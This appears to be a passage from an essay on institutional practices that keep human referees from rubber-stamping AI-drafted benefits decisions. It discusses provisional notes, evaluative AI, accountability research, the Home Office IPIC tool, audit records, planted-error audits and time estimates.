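Lind can properly contest the refusal only if Hale's letter gives his actual reasons for it. Courts and regulators get involved too late to ensure this, so much depends on how an office organizes its work. Some practices give officials a better chance of forming their own reasons before they sign, and others leave evidence of whether they did.

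### Writing down a view before seeing the AI's answer

After the hearing in the warehouse case, the referee could write a short note: "Deny, fairly sure. Three missed shifts after a warning, and I didn't believe the phone call. A record of the call would change my mind." The software would save the note with the time, and only then show her the AI's draft.

A worker who notes her own decision and reasons before reading the AI's draft has a record of what she thought without it. After reading a draft that denies a claim, even an honest worker can't reliably tell what she would have thought otherwise. If she wrote "pay" in her note and signs a denial an hour later, a supervisor can ask what in the draft persuaded her. If the note and the decision give the same grounds, she has good evidence that those grounds were hers.

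There is modest evidence that people make better decisions when software makes them think before they accept its advice. *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) describes experiments by Zana Buçinca and colleagues on this approach, called *cognitive forcing*. One design made participants decide before they saw the recommendation. Cognitive forcing slightly reduced reliance on wrong advice, but it did not significantly improve performance on the task, and participants liked it less than the alternatives.

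One possible explanation is that people who commit to an answer also resist good advice. If the system is more accurate than the referees, as in the invented test of 1,000 claims, a referee who always kept her first view would lose a lot of accuracy. So when her note and the draft disagree, she should have to explain her decision whether or not she changes her mind.

The practice adds little time, because the referee could write her note during the two minutes or so that Nevada's tool takes to produce a draft. But a hurried referee might write "deny, misconduct" every time, which would show that she had a view but not why she held it.

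### Evidence without a verdict

The referee still reads a draft that supports one result, even after she has written a note. Miller would often leave out the recommendation. He imagines two friends, Bluster and Prudence, with equally good judgment. Bluster always tells you the right decision and then defends it, while Prudence asks what you propose and gives you evidence for and against it. Miller thinks most decision software works like Bluster, and that people who focus on its recommendation may never seriously consider the alternatives.

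He calls software that works like Prudence *evaluative AI*. In the warehouse case, it would list the log and the warning as evidence of misconduct, and the worker's testimony about the phone call as evidence against it. The referee could ask for more evidence on either side before reaching her own conclusion. Koon (2025), in *A Beautiful Mind*, calls such tools "pre-conclusive" because people use the AI while they reason but draw the final conclusion themselves.

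Cruz could not work as she does now with a tool like this, because it would give her no recommendation to follow. Doyle would find her current approach harder, but if the tool listed six points against the worker and one in his favour, she could count them and sign. Choosing what to list also involves judgment, and the tool could miss the phone call. If the system is more accurate than the referees, withholding its recommendation would deprive them of useful information. Miller recommends the approach for medium- and high-stakes decisions that people make infrequently and have time to explore. A benefits appeal has high stakes for the worker, but a referee may decide hundreds a year.

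In *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 21 people, most of them experienced investors, to manage a portfolio for an imaginary cautious 40-year-old. Participants chose from 31 funds and used two AI assistants at different stages, in random order. One assistant recommended changes to the portfolio. The other made participants write down their plan and reasons, then commented on possible gaps, usually without recommending particular funds.

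| Result | AI recommended changes | AI commented on the person's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Average time on the task | 8.6 minutes | 17.5 minutes |
| Average number of funds examined | 12.9 | 19.7 |
| Felt confident in the decision | 86% | 67% |
| Felt satisfied after seeing the result | 43% | 67% |
| Said the AI gave them new insights | 67% | 52% |

Writing the plan took 8.4 minutes on average, nearly all of the extra time. People were more confident after a recommendation even though they had looked at fewer funds, so an official's confidence is poor evidence that she examined the file. The satisfaction figures partly reflect luck, because they depend on how the researchers' made-up prices moved.

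People made about 77% of their trades as planned after reading the AI's comments. They had recorded their reasons for those trades before reading the comments, which is the kind of record a court or a claimant would want. With the other assistant, which gave recommendations, 45% of trades followed a recommendation, but nobody can tell how many people would have made anyway.

The study was too small to settle much, and Reicherts and colleagues did not test whether the differences could be due to chance. They also combined writing a plan first with receiving comments instead of a recommendation, so it's unclear which of the two mattered. Participants split evenly over which assistant they preferred, but when Miller asked the audience at a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. People may like the idea of Prudence more than they like doing the extra work it requires.

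Reicherts and colleagues cite an experiment in which pilots over-relied on an AI less often when it gave them continuous information than when it recommended an airport. Combining the two led to faster decisions. A compromise would be to show the evidence first and the recommendation later.

### Telling people that they will have to explain

Officials may check more carefully if they know from the start that someone will question them. In 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment in which students did a simulated flying task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Students who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias than those who did not.

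In an earlier study by the same group, however, telling professional pilots that they would have to explain themselves made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. Telling experienced referees that they will have to explain themselves may therefore do little. Both studies used simple cockpit aids that could not write a pilot's explanation.

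In a 1999 review, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that accountability makes people more self-critical mainly if they learn about it before they form a view, don't know what their audience wants to hear, and expect questions about how they decided. People who know the audience's opinion tend to move towards it. People who have already committed themselves when they learn they will be questioned tend to defend what they have done. This fits the finding that people who had to explain a false report of their own opinion moved further towards the falsely reported opinion.

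If a department investigates only disagreements with the AI, as Nevada planned to, referees will quickly learn that agreeing causes less trouble. It would be better to choose cases at random, including those where the referee agreed, and ask what she checked. Announcing these checks takes almost no effort, but referees will stop taking them seriously if the department never does them.

### Reasons for accepting advice as well as rejecting it

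Some offices ask for an explanation only when an official rejects a computer's recommendation. The British Home Office, which is responsible for immigration, has a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) that recommends people for enforcement steps such as preparing their removal from the country. IPIC applies fixed rules, not machine learning. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* reported that officials had to explain rejecting a recommendation but not accepting one.

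The Home Office's manuals support that report. Privacy International (2025), a campaign group, obtained them through freedom of information requests and described them in a complaint to the ICO. But even a rejection requires little explanation. In the manual on removals, the caseworker chooses a reason from a list, which includes "reason not listed", and can add an optional comment. She must also update other records so that the tool doesn't recommend the same person again. She has 20 days to change a rejection but only five to change an acceptance.

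According to the manual, the reasons for rejections help the Home Office find faults in the tool's rules and data. That is sensible, but the people who face enforcement are those whose recommendations a caseworker accepted, and the tool doesn't require a reason for accepting one. According to a statement Privacy International published on behalf of affected clients, officials sometimes accept recommendations without giving reasons.

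The Home Office says that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations, and that an accepted recommendation isn't acted on until someone enters it in the main casework system. The manual also tells caseworkers to consult other case records before they decide. Booth (2024), in *Home Office AI tool may influence immigration decisions, critics say*, reported that the government says a human remains responsible for each decision. These practices don't show how often caseworkers accept a recommendation without checking it, and that would be hard to find out without recorded reasons. The ICO has allowed the Home Office to withhold the remaining redacted parts of the documents it disclosed.

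Requiring reasons for both choices would make accepting less of a shortcut. But if the form only has a box for "reasons for accepting", many officials will write "I agree with the recommendation". A better form would ask for the claimant's best point and the evidence that answers it. Baker, who has checked the file, could do this for the warehouse worker in a couple of minutes. Doyle would have to open the file first, though she could avoid this by asking the AI to fill in the box.

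### Keeping the advice and the order of events

A department can also save the AI's original draft, the instructions and documents given to the system, the referee's provisional note, her edits, and the time of each step. These records would show if a referee invented her reasons later, and would remind an honest one which ideas came from the draft. Such records would also have let the Argentine appeal court find out what the trial judge had asked his chatbot.

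Privacy International reports that the Home Office's privacy assessment provides for keeping IPIC recommendations for at least five years while deleting the other personal data. Someone reviewing a case in the fourth year could see what the tool recommended but might not be able to tell which facts it had used. Other Home Office systems may still hold those facts, but officials could have corrected or updated them since. To show whether the recommendation made sense at the time, the department would need to save a copy of the data as the tool received it.

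Automatic records take none of the referee's time, but they hold sensitive information about claimants, and staff may reasonably dislike having every click timed. A referee who expects a lawyer to read her questions may stop asking the AI for the best argument against her own view, or ask it on her phone instead. An office could limit these problems by letting supervisors open the records only for an appeal or a random audit, and by forbidding their use for measuring speed.

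The records also can't show whether she thought about the documents she opened, so someone still has to ask her.

### Audits that ask questions or plant errors

Samaha's *Rubber Stamps* (2025) discusses *thoughtfulness audits*, which check whether officials think about what they sign. Its abstract, reprinted in Notice & Comment's *Ad Law Reading Room*, counts these audits and live explanations among the most effective remedies but also the costliest. Cheaper measures, such as personal sign-offs and waiting periods, have limited effects, which is a problem for offices that rely on a signature to show that someone considered the case.

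In the simplest audit, a supervisor asks the referee about a decision she has just signed, before she can reread the file. The questions should go beyond the draft and ask, for example, what the worker said about the phone call and what evidence would have changed the result. Doyle could not answer the first question from a draft that left the call out, but Adler and Baker could answer it. The audit should still allow for a referee who weighed the case properly and forgot a detail.

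Suppose a referee decides 400 appeals a year and a supervisor audits 20 of them. If each audit takes 45 minutes of the supervisor's time and ten of the referee's, the audits take about 18 hours a year, or just under three minutes per decision. Samaha, quoted by Pasquale, says the cost of random audits depends partly on how sensitive decision-makers are to feedback. If one embarrassing interview changes a referee's habits, the department needs fewer audits.

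The department could also plant errors in some drafts and see whether the referee notices. Many airports test X-ray screeners in a similar way, by adding fictional images of weapons to scans of real bags. The method may also keep people alert. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching for objects in images missed 7% of them when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. If the same is true of errors in drafts, referees will overlook a larger share of them as AI systems improve and errors become rarer. Planted errors would partly offset this.

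A few planted errors can identify referees who check nothing, but they can't rank the careful ones. With five planted errors a year, a referee who catches 80% of errors on average has about a 26% chance of missing two or more. A referee who never opens the file will probably miss all five, unless the errors are obvious from the draft alone.

Planting errors is harder in Nevada than at an airport. Referees hold the hearings themselves, so they would notice if an old case wasn't theirs. The department would have to put the error into the draft for a live appeal and, if the referee signed it, stop the decision before it reached the worker. A mistake in that process could wrongly deny someone benefits. Referees should also know that the department plants errors, which is fairer to them and might make them more careful. In the experiments with swapped photographs, people noticed more swaps when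 they had reason to doubt the researcher.

Besides their cost, audits face another obstacle. Samaha points out that the people who want them often lack the power to impose them. In a 2026 review of his article for Jotwell, an online law journal, Daniel Walters describes the choice as a trade-off between the resources spent on making decisions and the quality of those decisions. He explains that a rubber stamp often compares badly with the alternatives because it adds a step for a second person but does little to improve the result if she doesn't think. Rubber-stamping is easiest to defend for low-priority decisions, so audits should concentrate on disputed facts and serious losses rather than routine calculations.

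### Better thinking or only better prose

Once an AI can write the reasons, requiring an official to give them no longer makes the official read the file. Samaha warns in the paper's abstract that rubber-stamping becomes easier to hide and harder to stop when reasons can be automated with little effort. If a department responds by requiring longer explanations, Doyle can get them from the AI with one more request.

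Asking a referee for her reasons is more useful when thinking about the case is easier than finding a way around the request. A note she must write before she sees the draft is therefore better than a summary she writes afterwards, and a conversation with a supervisor is better than either. She could still get around any of these. She could upload the transcript to a private chatbot and copy its opinion into her note, which would also send a claimant's personal information to an outside company. She could also use the chatbot to prepare for the conversation with her supervisor, although she would then learn something about the case, even if only after she had signed.

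A department could test whether requiring written reasons improves referees' thinking by measuring its effect on their decisions. Suppose it plants five errors in the draft given to each of 200 referees, and requires half of them to give written reasons for accepting a draft. If both groups catch about 40% of the errors, the requirement has produced more writing without improving the decisions. If the group that gives reasons catches 55% instead, the extra writing is probably making people check. The department should also count how often each group rejects correct drafts, since a referee could catch every error by rejecting everything.

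### What fits into five minutes

The publicity for Nevada's programme promised a ruling in five minutes. The estimates below are for a simple appeal in which the referee held the hearing herself. They assume a reading speed of about 240 words a minute and an 800-word draft.

| Task | Referee's time |
|---|---|
| Write a provisional view while the AI produces its draft | 1–2 minutes |
| Read the draft | 3–4 minutes |
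| Check the documents it cites and look for missing ones | 3–5 minutes |
| Answer the worker's best point in her own words | 2–3 minutes |
| Save the drafts, instructions and times automatically | None |

The total is 9 to 14 minutes, which is close to the lower end of the department's later estimate of 10 to 30 minutes for human review. In five minutes she could write her note and read the draft, but she could not check its facts against the file or answer the worker. She also could not reread the transcript, because a 20-minute hearing produces about 3,000 words, which would take her more than 12 minutes to read.

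Five minutes might be almost enough for Adler, who had weighed the evidence and decided before the draft arrived. She would need to confirm that the draft gives her reasons and add the phone call if it is missing. Five minutes is not enough for Baker, who forms her reasons while she checks the file.

A department could therefore use the provisional note to decide how much time each case gets. If the note and the draft agree on the result and the main grounds, the referee finishes the decision in about six minutes. If they disagree, or she wrote that she was unsure, she takes 30. In the invented record, the note and the draft disagree on about 214 of 1,000 claims, so giving only those claims the longer review would bring the average to about 11 minutes. Claims on which the referee was unsure would raise that average, and the method would still miss any claim on which she and the system make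 the same mistake.

It would also give referees a reason to write whatever they expect the draft to conclude, because agreement saves them 24 minutes. To counter this, the department could also send a random sample of the agreed cases for the longer review. If it can't manage even that, it would be more honest to let the system decide the simplest claims openly, with a right of appeal to a person who has time to consider the case. Nevada would probably have to change its law to allow this, because the decision currently belongs to the referee.
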